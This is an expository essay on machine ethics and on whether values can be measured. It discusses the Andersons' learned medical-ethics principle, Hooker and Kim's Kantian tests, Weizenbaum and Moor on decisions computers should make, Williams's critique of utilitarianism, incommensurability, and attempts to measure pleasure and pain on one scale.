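Anderson and colleagues started with medicine, where they expected ethicists to agree more often. *MedEthEx* used the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for the patient's autonomy, not doing harm, doing good, and justice. In the test problem, a patient refuses a recommended treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Justice played no part, so each act received three scores, one for each remaining principle, from −2 for seriously violating the duty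 to +2 for fully satisfying it.

The problem had 18 possible cases. The researchers gave the machine four of them with the right answers, along with the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit the examples. It began with the hypothesis that every act is preferable to every other, and narrowed it until it covered the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The resulting rules set minimum differences between the scores. Under such a rule, for instance, an act might be preferable if it is at least 1 point better on preventing harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy.

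In words, the principle the machine learned is that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty not to harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. A refusal is not fully autonomous if, for example, it comes from pain, pressure or an irrational fear. The principle gave the expected answer in the other 14 cases. But the expected answers came from one book on medical decisions, by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the researchers assumed that other bioethicists would agree. The test therefore shows only that a short rule can reproduce one body of judgements.

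The machine's principle doesn't simply add up the three duties. The following scores are invented, and list harm, benefit and autonomy in that order.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Learned principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully autonomous, some harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | Try again |
| Fully autonomous, great harm | (2, 0, −2) | (−2, 0, 2) | Accept |

The two acts in each row have equal totals. If we weight the duties before adding, preventing harm must count for more than autonomy to give the first row's verdict and for less to give the second's, so no fixed weights give both. Someone could keep the sum by scoring a fully autonomous refusal at 5 instead of 2, but they would be choosing that number because it gives the verdict.

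The Andersons later put a version of the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and emails an overseer if they refuse for too long. When they described this robot for a general audience, they left out the condition that a refusal must be less than fully autonomous before the robot challenges it. Without that condition, the principle is much more paternalistic, because it would require the robot to challenge even a clear-headed adult whenever harm would follow. A more general successor, *GENETH*, can make such a change easier to find, because it traces each clause of a principle back to the cases that produced it.

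### Testing reasons for consistency

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim of Carnegie Mellon University objected to using ethicists' verdicts as training data. They argued that moral intuitions vary with irrelevant features of a situation and that experts' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. The Andersons would not let a machine decide where experts disagree, but Hooker and Kim replied that a machine sometimes has to act and that doing nothing is also a choice.

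They proposed to derive ethics from the consistency of an agent's reasons, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. An agent acts on a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Since a good reason is good for anyone, an agent who adopts a plan implicitly approves of everyone else's adopting it. Hooker and Kim wrote this requirement in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

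C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that a performs the act. The part beginning ∀x means that everyone to whom the reasons apply performs the act. P means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can believe this without being irrational.

Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock the watches up and he couldn't get away with it. He can't rationally believe that his reasons would still hold, so his plan fails the test. Ella plans to miss dinner when she finds an injured person. Her plan passes, because hosts could still rely on their guests on nearly all other evenings.

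An agent might try to pass the test by describing a plan narrowly. An ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss could say that this rarely happens, so sirens would still work if every driver did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general plan that fits his actual reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real plan is to use it whenever punctuality is important, which fails the test.

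Their next principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans. If you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming, someone who pulls you back from an empty road violates your autonomy. Someone who pulls you out of the path of a car you hadn't noticed does not, because you never planned to cross in front of one. Hooker and Kim apply these two tests before telling the agent to maximise expected utility. By utility they mean whatever the agent regards as an end in itself, such as happiness, but they do not explain how to measure it.

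The order matters in one of their examples, where a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, although −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. This objection is strong against a sum of duties but weaker against the rule the Andersons' machine learned, which lets a fully autonomous refusal stand without adding anything up. However, that rule covered only decisions about a single patient, not decisions affecting many people.

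The two approaches also disagree about a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make her slightly more comfortable. The Andersons say the machine should not notify her overseer. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying the overseer does more good, and they deny that it violates her autonomy, because it does not stop her from doing anything she plans to do. She may not want the overseer to know, but they do not count a preference as a plan. They therefore favour notifying the overseer, unless she would lose privileges that she had not agreed to risk.

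Many people would still feel the machine had treated her disrespectfully. Hooker and Kim can say that this is the kind of intuition they set out to avoid, but the case then depends on their definition of autonomy, and logic alone cannot show that the definition is right. They acknowledge that people must still supply the facts and identify the plans. The formulas make it easier to see where people disagree, in this case over what counts as interference.

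### Can every ethics be rewritten as maximisation?

Utilitarians have two replies to all these systems. The first is that the duties are useful rules of thumb for increasing happiness. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* accepts that a machine should begin with Ross's duties, since it will often lack time and information, but argues that a mature machine may have a single duty, to produce enough expected welfare. The second reply, which the same paper makes to the Andersons, is that they put numbers on ethical values as a utilitarian does. This is fair, but scoring each duty from −2 to 2 doesn't commit anyone to adding the scores.

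The other reply, which philosophers now call "consequentialising", is more ambitious. Given any consistent ranking of acts, one can number the worst act 1, the next worst 2, and so on, with equal numbers for ties. Anyone who follows the ranking is then maximising a function. This always works for a finite list of acts but can fail for infinitely many, for instance if honesty and happiness both vary continuously and the slightest gain in honesty outranks any gain in happiness. That problem does not arise for a machine choosing from a short list.

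Nozick anticipated the point that any moral theory can be restated as maximising a function. For any moral theory T, define f(A) = 0 if T forbids act A and f(A) = 1 if it does not. A person who obeys T always maximises f when a permissible act is available. Nozick called such functions "gimmicky" and compared them with the numbers in utility theory. Utility in that theory is only a number constructed from our preferences, so nobody would offer it as an answer to Aristotle's question of whether there is one thing for the sake of which we do everything.

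For a programmer, f has the more practical defect that a program must work out what T forbids before it can calculate f. The rewriting therefore saves no work and gives no guidance about cases that T leaves open. Bentham's sum, by contrast, is supposed to give us information about an act that we didn't have before we added up the pleasures.

Nozick's own principle also shows that the function may have to change with the options. His act A has weights of 2 for right and 1 for wrong, and his act B has 52 and 50. Suppose a third act, C, has 43 and 40. If the only options are A and B, or A and C, both are permissible. But if the only options are B and C, B is forbidden, because it adds 10 units of wrong for 9 of right. If each act had one fixed value and the permissible acts were those with the highest value available, B and C would both have to equal A, yet C would have to exceed B, which is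 impossible. A utilitarian can treat "B when C is available" as a different act from "B when A is available" and give it a different number, but that number then no longer depends only on B's results.

The function may also depend on who is acting. Suppose Ella and two colleagues have each promised to be home for their own child's birthday. If Ella leaves work on time, the other two must stay and break their promises, and if she stays, they can both go. Many people think she may keep her own promise. We can represent this view by having each person score their own broken promise as −3 and anyone else's as −1. For Ella, leaving scores −2 and staying scores −3. For either colleague, Ella's leaving scores −4 and her staying scores −1. Ella and her colleagues therefore rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, even though the children's total disappointment is the same whoever calculates it.

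How someone brings about a result can matter in the same way. You might stop P from murdering Q by lying to P or by persuading him not to do it. Q survives either way, and everyone might end up equally happy, but a function that fits Nozick's judgement has to score the lie lower. Nozick did not rule out that a more natural quantity might underlie such judgements, and a utilitarian could look for it in the long-term effects of lying on trust. Finding it there would be a discovery about happiness, and it would require evidence about how lies affect people, which the ranking of acts cannot supply.

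## The case against treating ethics as calculation

Nozick gave up the single total but still hoped to write morality down as features and weights. Other critics thought it was a mistake to try to write morality down at all, even if psychologists could measure every pleasure and economists could predict every consequence. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that some decisions need a kind of judgement that people should not hand over to a machine. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that someone who always acts to maximise the total becomes estranged from his own convictions. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang argued that some goods are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, and so cannot be placed on a single scale.

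### Weizenbaum on judges and therapists

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that crudely imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics*, people's reactions shocked him. Some psychiatrists saw the program as evidence that computers would soon perform psychotherapy, and even computer scholars at MIT told it their intimate thoughts. Weizenbaum set out his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

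Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short summary of the same title, deciding is a computation that someone could in principle program, while choosing depends on judgement, which can also take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Suppose a magistrate has to sentence two shoplifters with identical records. A program could estimate each one's chance of reoffending and look up the usual fine. The magistrate may also see that one of them is deeply ashamed, and fine him less because she knows from her own life what shame is like. On Weizenbaum's view, a program that arrived at the same fine would not have judged him.

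Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence, however great, must remain alien to some human affairs because a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world. He repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he could see no way to set a limit to that intelligence. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum allows that computers may sometimes reach "correct" judicial and psychiatric decisions, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

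Weizenbaum defended the example of psychotherapy against John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. Surgeons have to distance themselves from a patient to cut into living flesh, and he thought many of them come to see their patients, and eventually themselves, as objects. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves the same way, and that this would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

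This objection is closer to utilitarianism than it sounds, because a change in how people see themselves is a consequence that anyone calculating the effects of computer therapy could try to include. McCarthy (1976) made a similar point in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, writing that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He added that if someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, we should criticise the assumptions and not rationality.

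Weizenbaum also worried that people stop asking some questions once they start to calculate. The University of St Andrews' lecture slides on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarise one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but thought moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. A comparison of bombs and mines could be accurate without anyone asking whether either was justified. McCarthy could reply that the scientists should have added "neither" to their options, but someone would still have to think of adding it.

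Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from another culture may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at treating bacterial infections though it never has one. MYCIN, a 1970s program with over 200 rules, recommended drugs for such infections and could explain its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. Where people disagree about which decisions are correct, as they do about prison sentences, Moor proposed to assess a computer by the reasons it gives. He thought a computer could conceivably support its sentencing decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

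This is a good reply to "always and necessarily", because Weizenbaum's point about experience does not show that every reason a computer could give would be bad. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his more modest claim that, since we have no way of making computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". That claim could stop being true, and people would have to keep checking whether it still holds.

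Moor argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. He thought this would leave computers plenty to do, because people rarely change their basic goals. But a magistrate sentencing a shoplifter has to set priorities whenever mercy makes it slightly harder to deter others, so Moor's exception may cover much of what Weizenbaum wanted to protect. Moor also insisted that people remain responsible for the decisions they delegate, since nobody can sue a computer. He imagined a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only picked out the employees with the least seniority. The shoplifter may reasonably want his sentence to come from someone who can answer to him for it, even though Weizenbaum's argument does not show that a computer would sentence him badly.

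### George and Jim

Williams's objection applies equally to someone who does the sums in his head. In the second half of his book with Smart, Williams describes two men whom a utilitarian would find easy to advise.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

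Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, wanders into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians, picked at random, to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured visitor, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he accepts, the captain will let the others go, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the Indians are begging him to accept.

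On a utilitarian view, George should obviously take the job and Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought the answer for George was wrong. He thought the answer for Jim was probably right, but that nobody could establish this by asking only the utilitarian's questions.

Those questions leave out who does what. A utilitarian holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. Williams called this "negative responsibility". He accepted that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the killings. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Pedro and the captain have intentions of their own, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative.

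A programmer could try to capture this difference with weights like those in the example of Ella and her colleagues' promises. If Jim scores a killing by Pedro as −1 and a killing by himself as −w, then refusing scores −20 and shooting scores −w, so he should shoot if w is less than 20. But the programmer still has to find w, and Williams explained why measuring how terrible Jim would feel won't supply it. If Jim regards his horror as only an unpleasant experience, it is one man's bad feeling against nineteen lives, and counting it seems almost indecent. If he regards it as his sense that shooting would be wrong, then measuring how unpleasant it is will not tell him whether shooting is right.

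Williams also argued that a consistent utilitarian should give Jim's horror no weight. He imagined a majority so prejudiced that the mere sight of a harmless racial minority makes them miserable. If their misery counts and there are enough of them, the sum may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian could avoid this by ignoring distress that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But Jim's horror and George's scruples would then count for nothing too.

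Williams's main concern was integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and the convictions they most identify with. Utilitarians need people to care about things other than maximising happiness, since otherwise there would be nothing for anyone to be happy about. People build their lives around some of these things, as George might around opposing chemical weapons. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set such a commitment aside whenever other people's plans change the total happiness at stake, because he would then serve only to turn everybody's projects, including his own, into the best available outcome.

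A utilitarian can reply that the total already includes George's distress at giving up his commitment. That may be true, and the sum may be correct, but it shows only which outcome is best. Williams was asking why that should determine what George does.

Smart accepted what utilitarianism implies in hard cases. He accused people of "rule worship" if they kept to a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good. He considered a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. He disliked the conclusion, but admitted that a utilitarian might have to act unjustly in such a case. This reply is powerful in Jim's case, because nineteen people he could have saved would die so that he could avoid killing someone himself. Williams found the charge of self-indulgence unsettling, though he said that it amounted only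 to asking Jim to look at his feelings as a utilitarian would. The reply is weaker in George's case, because his refusal would cost his family a decent salary and might speed up the research, but would not certainly lead to anyone's death.

### Hare's two levels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave utilitarians a way to sympathise with George. His *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not killing, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose these principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare's imagined "archangel", with superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, would need only the critical level. Hare argued that the rest of us should mostly rely on good principles, because we are short of time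 and information and tend to favour ourselves.

Suppose that on a hundred occasions a woman feels sure that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it. She is right sixty times, and breaking the promise gains 5 units of happiness each time. The other forty times, self-interest has misled her, and breaking it loses 10. If she breaks every promise, she loses 100 units overall, so she would do better to keep them all, even though most of her calculations are correct. For the same reason, a utilitarian can want chemists to have scruples as strong as George's and people to be horrified at killing, without denying that Jim should shoot.

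Williams had already criticised this kind of defence in 1973. He argued that people cannot be spontaneous while reassuring themselves that their spontaneity is for the best. He also pointed out that the world might go best if few people, or none, thought as utilitarians. He held that if utilitarians then asked only that people think in whatever way is best, nothing worth calling utilitarianism would remain. And if a few officials kept the utilitarian reasoning to themselves and encouraged everyone else to follow simpler rules, they would be manipulating the public. Hare's version avoids this manipulation as long as the same people think at both levels. For example, parents can work out calmly which principles to teach their children and still feel bound by those principles themselves.

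One of Williams's other arguments supports Hare, since it gives, as Williams admitted, a utilitarian reason not to think like a utilitarian. A utilitarian must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome, so a captain who knows that his visitors are utilitarians can get them to do almost anything by threatening something worse. Visitors who reliably refuse, even when people die as a result, give him less reason to make the threat.

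Hare's defence works less well for a machine. He recommended simple principles because human beings calculate badly, so the better a machine calculates, the less reason there is for it to follow them. Only the argument about threats still applies, since a captain could exploit a machine's objective function as easily as a visitor's benevolence. Hare's account of George also fails to answer part of Williams's objection. It explains why George's scruples are useful, but their usefulness is not his reason for refusing the job.

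### Two careers and a small improvement

Williams also doubted that every good has an equivalent in some other good. He described a landowner who, when the government wants to destroy his avenue of lime trees for a motorway, asks for a penny in compensation because nothing could compensate him. Valuing a statistical life assumes that people will trade risk for money at some rate, but Williams called it "just a dogma" that any finite loss must have a price. The landowner might still have a complete ranking, with the trees above any amount of money. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that some pairs of options have no such ranking.

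Suppose Maya could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She knows a great deal about both careers, and after long reflection she judges that neither would be better for her. The small-improvement argument then goes as follows:

1. The career in law is neither better nor worse than the career in music.
2. A career in law with £500 more a year is better than the original career in law.
3. The better-paid career in law is still not better than the career in music.
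4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good.

Neither option is therefore better than the other, and they are not equally good. Raz called such options incommensurable, by which he meant that they cannot be compared. Chang thought they can be compared and stand in a fourth relation, which she called being "on a par".

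Either view is a problem for an objective function. If a program gives each career a single number, law must score higher than music, lower than music or the same. If both score 10 and the extra £500 adds 0.1, the better-paid law job beats music by 10.1 to 10, which contradicts the third step, that it is not better than music. Giving either original career a higher score contradicts the first step, that neither is better than the other. More precise measurement would not help, because the problem comes from giving each option a single number.

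A programmer could use several functions instead of one, and treat one career as better than another only when all the functions agree. For example, one function might give income a weight of 0.7 and artistic fulfilment 0.3, and a second might reverse the weights.

| Career | Income | Fulfilment | Mostly income | Mostly fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Law, better paid | 11 | 2 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
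| Music | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Both functions rank the better-paid job above the original one, but they disagree about music, so the program can only rule out the original job. It also needs a record of Maya's earlier choices. Otherwise, if it allows any exchange that is not for the worse, she could give up the better-paid job for music, and later music for the original job in law. She would then earn £500 a year less, even though neither exchange by itself made her worse off.

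A utilitarian may say that Maya does not know which career is better. This is plausible, because careers are hard to predict. But if ignorance were the whole explanation, she would still have a best guess about each, and a program could rank the guesses. Chang also gave cases in which ignorance is less likely, such as comparing the taste of coffee with that of tea when both are in front of you. Broome has suggested instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so there is no exact salary at which law becomes the better career. If he is right, the small-improvement argument does not show that there is a fourth relation. But a programmer who assigns exact numbers would still be imposing a sharp boundary that the values do not have.

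### Refusing to calculate is also a choice

Good's work with Card on medical decisions suggests a reply to all three arguments. A hospital that refuses to put a price on life still has to distribute money and dialysis machines, and refusing to calculate only lets it avoid saying how. If it has ten machines and fourteen patients, four will go without, whether or not values are incommensurable. Leaving the choice to human judgement does not guarantee a wise one. In 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander described in *Life* magazine how a committee in Seattle chose patients for dialysis using criteria that included net worth and occupation.

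Williams knew the argument that rough figures are better than none, but he replied that whatever people can measure gains prestige and too much weight in the decision. Suppose the hospital scores its patients by how many years of life they would gain, and one of them looks after a disabled brother. Because the brother has no score, the committee may come to see him as a sentimental distraction. A partial calculation can therefore give a worse answer than no calculation, even if every figure in it is correct.

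This is a serious objection to ranking the patients by years gained, but the hospital can state its reasons without combining them into one score. It could exclude anyone whom dialysis would not help and draw lots among the rest. With a lottery, everyone can see how the machines are allocated, and the result does not imply that the winners' lives are worth more.

A hospital would find it harder to decide by lottery how many dialysis machines to buy. Any budget implies a rate of exchange between dialysis and the other things the hospital could have bought, such as hip replacements, and one could estimate that rate with Card and Good's method. Raz and Chang can accept this but deny that the hospital has discovered what the treatments are worth. The rate reflects what the hospital chose, and a different choice might have been no worse.

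## Can pleasure and suffering be measured on one scale?

A hedonist would tell the landowner who won't put a price on his lime trees that they matter only for the pleasure they give, so he has to compare only some pleasures with others, rather than trees with money. The same goes for Maya's careers in law and music. Hedonism thus replaces many kinds of value with one, which is useful only if people can measure it.

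Suppose Nadia sings in a choir on Mondays and swims on Thursdays. She needs a unit that fits both singing and swimming to work out which evening gives her more pleasure. Swimming also makes her shoulder ache, so she needs a zero and a rate at which pleasure makes up for pain to work out whether a Thursday is better than an evening of feeling nothing. If the council can afford to keep only the pool or the choir's hall, it needs a unit that is the same for Nadia as for Tomasz, who only swims. Nadia could have one of these without the others. For example, she might know exactly when she feels neither good nor bad, but have no idea how far above that point singing takes her.

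### Is pleasure one thing?

The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright doubted that "pleasure" names a single thing that could have a unit. *The Hedonic Good*, based on his Gifford Lectures of 1959–60 and published in a 1963 book, distinguishes three forms of pleasure. Passive pleasure is the pleasantness of sensations, such as the taste of an apple. Active pleasure comes from doing something one is keen on. The pleasure of satisfaction comes from getting what one wanted, whether or not the thing itself is pleasant. Nadia may get all three from the pool, because the water is warm, she enjoys practising her stroke, and she is pleased to finish her fortieth length.

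Von Wright also denied that pleasantness is a quality we sense, like sweetness. Someone eating an apple tastes that it is sour and juicy, and may like it for those reasons, but doesn't taste its pleasantness as well. He thought the clearest way to say that an apple tastes good is "I like the taste of this apple", which describes a relation between a person and a taste. An instrument that analysed only the taste would therefore not detect the pleasure.

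Many hedonists agree that pleasures have no feeling in common. In *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Simmons (1986) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy. The same is true of suffering, since a headache feels nothing like fear.

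The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like loudness. A tinkling bell and a honking horn sound different, but we can still say which is louder. Roger Crisp, in his 2003 workshop paper *Hedonism Reconsidered*, thought this didn't solve the problem. We can hear that a bell and a horn are both loud, but he thought we find no such shared quality when we attend to a good meal and a country walk.

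Crisp's own reply was that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it, at that moment, because of how it feels. Other hedonists had said the person must want it to continue. But someone can enjoy a faint whiff of perfume while knowing that much more of it would make her sick. On Crisp's account, she needs to want only the whiff she is having. An artist might find creative work horribly stressful but want the stress because she believes it is valuable. Her stress doesn't count as pleasant on this account, because she doesn't want it for how it feels.

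Simmons thought that painfulness belongs to the feeling itself, and that a wish to end the feeling is separate and could in principle be missing. He therefore used people's wishes only to identify the painful kinds of feeling. On his account, a feeling is painful if it belongs to a kind that generally makes people want it to stop. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers so that he could think clearly. He was certainly in pain, although on balance he wanted to remain in that state. One could say that part of him wanted the pain to stop, but on Simmons's view he could have been in pain without that wish.

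The same experience can get a positive number on one account and a negative number on the other. Von Wright described a parent playfully pinching a child, who laughs. He thought the child feels a pain and likes it, with no greater pleasure to outweigh it. On Crisp's account the pinch is pleasant, because the child wants it for how it feels. On Simmons's account it is painful if sensations of that kind usually make people want them to stop.

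### A unit for pain

Simmons nevertheless thought that one could construct a scale for all pains. He began with loudness, since people can say that one sound is about three times as loud as another. He argued that every experience has an intensity in this sense, and that because a headache's painfulness can't be separated from the headache, doubling the headache's intensity makes it twice as painful. This would give each kind of pain its own ratio scale, but it wouldn't yet let us compare a headache with grief.

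To compare different kinds of suffering, Simmons imagined a person who cares only about avoiding pain. Her headache slowly gets worse until she presses a button to stop it, and its intensity at that point is the "minimally objectionable" intensity for headaches. The same procedure gives a threshold for grief and every other kind of suffering, and Simmons treats all these thresholds as equally painful. A headache at three times its threshold is then exactly as bad as grief at three times its own.

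The scale depends on what "three times as intense" means, and even for sounds there is more than one answer. Fechner, whose method Edgeworth borrowed, counted just noticeable differences. Making a sound ten times as powerful adds roughly the same number of these whatever its starting power. In the twentieth century the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge ratios directly, and found that a sound must be about ten times as powerful to seem twice as loud. If three tones are each ten times as powerful as the one before, they are equally spaced by Fechner's method, like 1, 2 and 3, but more like 1, 2 and 4 by Stevens's. Both methods put the tones in the same order, but only Stevens's makes the second gap larger than the first.

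Simmons's method also uses the mildest pains to set the conversion rate for the worst. If the woman presses the button for headaches at an intensity of 2, a migraine of 20 counts as 10. If she is slightly more patient and waits until 2.2, the same migraine counts as about 9.1. Even with exact thresholds, two pains that are equally bad when they are barely worth stopping may not be equally bad at ten times the intensity. Simmons argued that they must be, because both have changed by the same factor. That follows only if badness rises in proportion to intensity for every kind of pain, which his loudness analogy doesn't establish.

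### Crossing zero

Von Wright's account is more helpful about where to put zero on the scale. He held that between the pleasant and the unpleasant lies a zone of states that are indifferent, not just hard to classify. Nadia is presumably in this zone for much of her bus ride to the pool. A hedonist can put zero there, although the zone is a range rather than a point, and Nadia may not notice exactly when she leaves it.

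But von Wright warned against treating pain as negative pleasure. English pairs "pleasure" with "pain", while German pairs *Lust* with *Unlust* and has a separate word for pain, *Schmerz*. We say that we have a pain in a tooth, but not that we have a pleasure in the mouth when we eat an apple. He concluded that bodily pain is a kind of sensation, whereas calling something pleasant is a way of valuing it, and that the opposite of "pleasant" is "unpleasant". An instrument that detected pain perfectly would therefore still give the wrong result for the child's pinch.

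Knowing where zero lies also doesn't determine how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. Simmons argued that no single scale could measure this. Suppose someone can choose between feeling nothing much either way and having a barely worthwhile pleasure together with a barely objectionable pain. He thought she should be indifferent. Now suppose both the pleasure and the pain are a hundred times as intense. If they were on the same scale, they should still cancel out, but most people would rather feel nothing than have ecstasy and agony together.

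Simmons also tried a fixed rate of exchange. Suppose the worst agony imaginable is 50 units of pain, and each unit takes 10 units of pleasure to offset. A pleasure of 500 units would then be worth enduring that agony for. Simmons thought it very unlikely that any pleasure is that good, whatever rate one chooses. He concluded that utilitarians have to keep separate accounts of pleasure and suffering and weigh them against each other when they conflict.

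The argument about the worst agony is weaker than it looks, because a scale can include values that nothing reaches. If the best pleasures stop at 40 and the worst pains go down to −500, both can still be measured on one scale. The argument about ecstasy and agony is better, but it may show only that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. Suppose the badness of pain rises with the square of its intensity, while the value of pleasure rises in proportion to its intensity. A pain ten times as strong as the mildest then has a value of −100, and a pleasure ten times as strong as the mildest has a value of 10. Both values are on one scale, and because they add up to −90, anyone using it would prefer feeling nothing to having both experiences.

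This reply creates a problem for the hedonist, however, because nothing in pleasure and suffering themselves suggests squaring one and not the other. The only reason to do so is to match what people would accept, so the numbers now represent preferences about feelings. Von Wright noticed that people do trade pleasure against pain, putting up with the painful part of a mixed experience because the pleasure outweighs it. But Nadia can judge that tonight's swim was worth the sore shoulder without knowing how much pleasure would outweigh the pain of a broken leg.

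### Whose threshold?

People would not all press Simmons's button at the same moment, so he used the thresholds of whoever is making the moral decision. Measuring each person's pain by that person's own threshold might give different numbers to two people with exactly the same headache, and he thought a hedonist can't say that identical states of mind are bad to different degrees.

Suppose a single pill can cure either one stranger's headache or another's nausea. The headache has an intensity of 6 and the nausea 10, each on its own scale.

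| Decision maker | Headache threshold | Nausea threshold | Badness of headache | Badness of nausea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tomasz | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

Nadia should give the pill to the person with the headache, and Tomasz should give it to the person with nausea, even though they agree about everything the strangers feel. Simmons accepted that utilitarians' standards may differ slightly, but expected the differences would rarely matter in practice. A programmer would have to choose whose thresholds to use, and the program would apply them to everyone.

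Crisp proposed a unit that does not depend on who is deciding, perhaps a minute of some experience that a person prefers to nothing, with a stated strength of preference. He thought this would allow comparisons between people as well as within one life. In his account, a person shows a stronger desire for something by choosing it over more alternatives, or by feeling more satisfied at getting it and more disappointed at missing it.

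If Nadia would choose swimming over ten other activities and Tomasz would choose it over five, the difference may only mean that he likes more things. Someone who feels everything faintly could rank the activities just as she does. Her disappointment when the pool is shut might reveal more, but that is also a feeling and would have to be compared with his. Crisp's unit therefore works between people only if there is already some way to compare how strongly they feel.

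### The hedonimeter and the citizen's dial

Edgeworth avoided these difficulties in *Mathematical Psychics* by imagining a hedonimeter, a perfect machine that continuously records the height of a person's pleasure. Its index flickers with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, and stays for "whole hours in the neighbourhood of zero". Happiness over any period is the area between the recorded curve and the zero line. He asked readers to accept the machine as an idealisation, and nobody has built one.

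In the early 1970s the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed something much cruder for Chile. According to the historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in Salvador Allende's socialist government, wrote to Beer in July 1971 to ask how to manage the industries it was nationalising. Beer arrived that November. The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, was meant to collect daily figures from the factories by telex and use one mainframe computer to check them for signs of trouble.

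Stafford Beer's Project Cyberfolk (1972) was a plan to measure the public's happiness from their homes. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, who describes a device with a dial like a voltmeter's. People would move its pointer anywhere between extreme unhappiness and complete bliss. Beer called the device an algedonic meter, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. He planned to connect the meters through the television networks and add up the readings, so that officials and the public could both see the nation's total happiness at any moment.

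Beer meant the dials to give the government feedback, not a total to maximise. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away without calculating how much the burn hurts. Similarly, a minister whose televised speech made pointers drop all over Chile would know that something was wrong and could ask what it was. This only requires each person to use their own dial in roughly the same way throughout the speech, so one person's 3 doesn't have to mean the same as another's.

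Adding up the readings brings back the stricter requirement. Suppose that during the speech 900 households move their pointers up by 1 point and 100 move theirs down by 10. The total falls by 100, although nine households in ten are happier. Whether the country as a whole is worse off depends on whether a point means the same in every house. Displaying how many pointers had gone up and how many down would have avoided the problem and given the minister more information.

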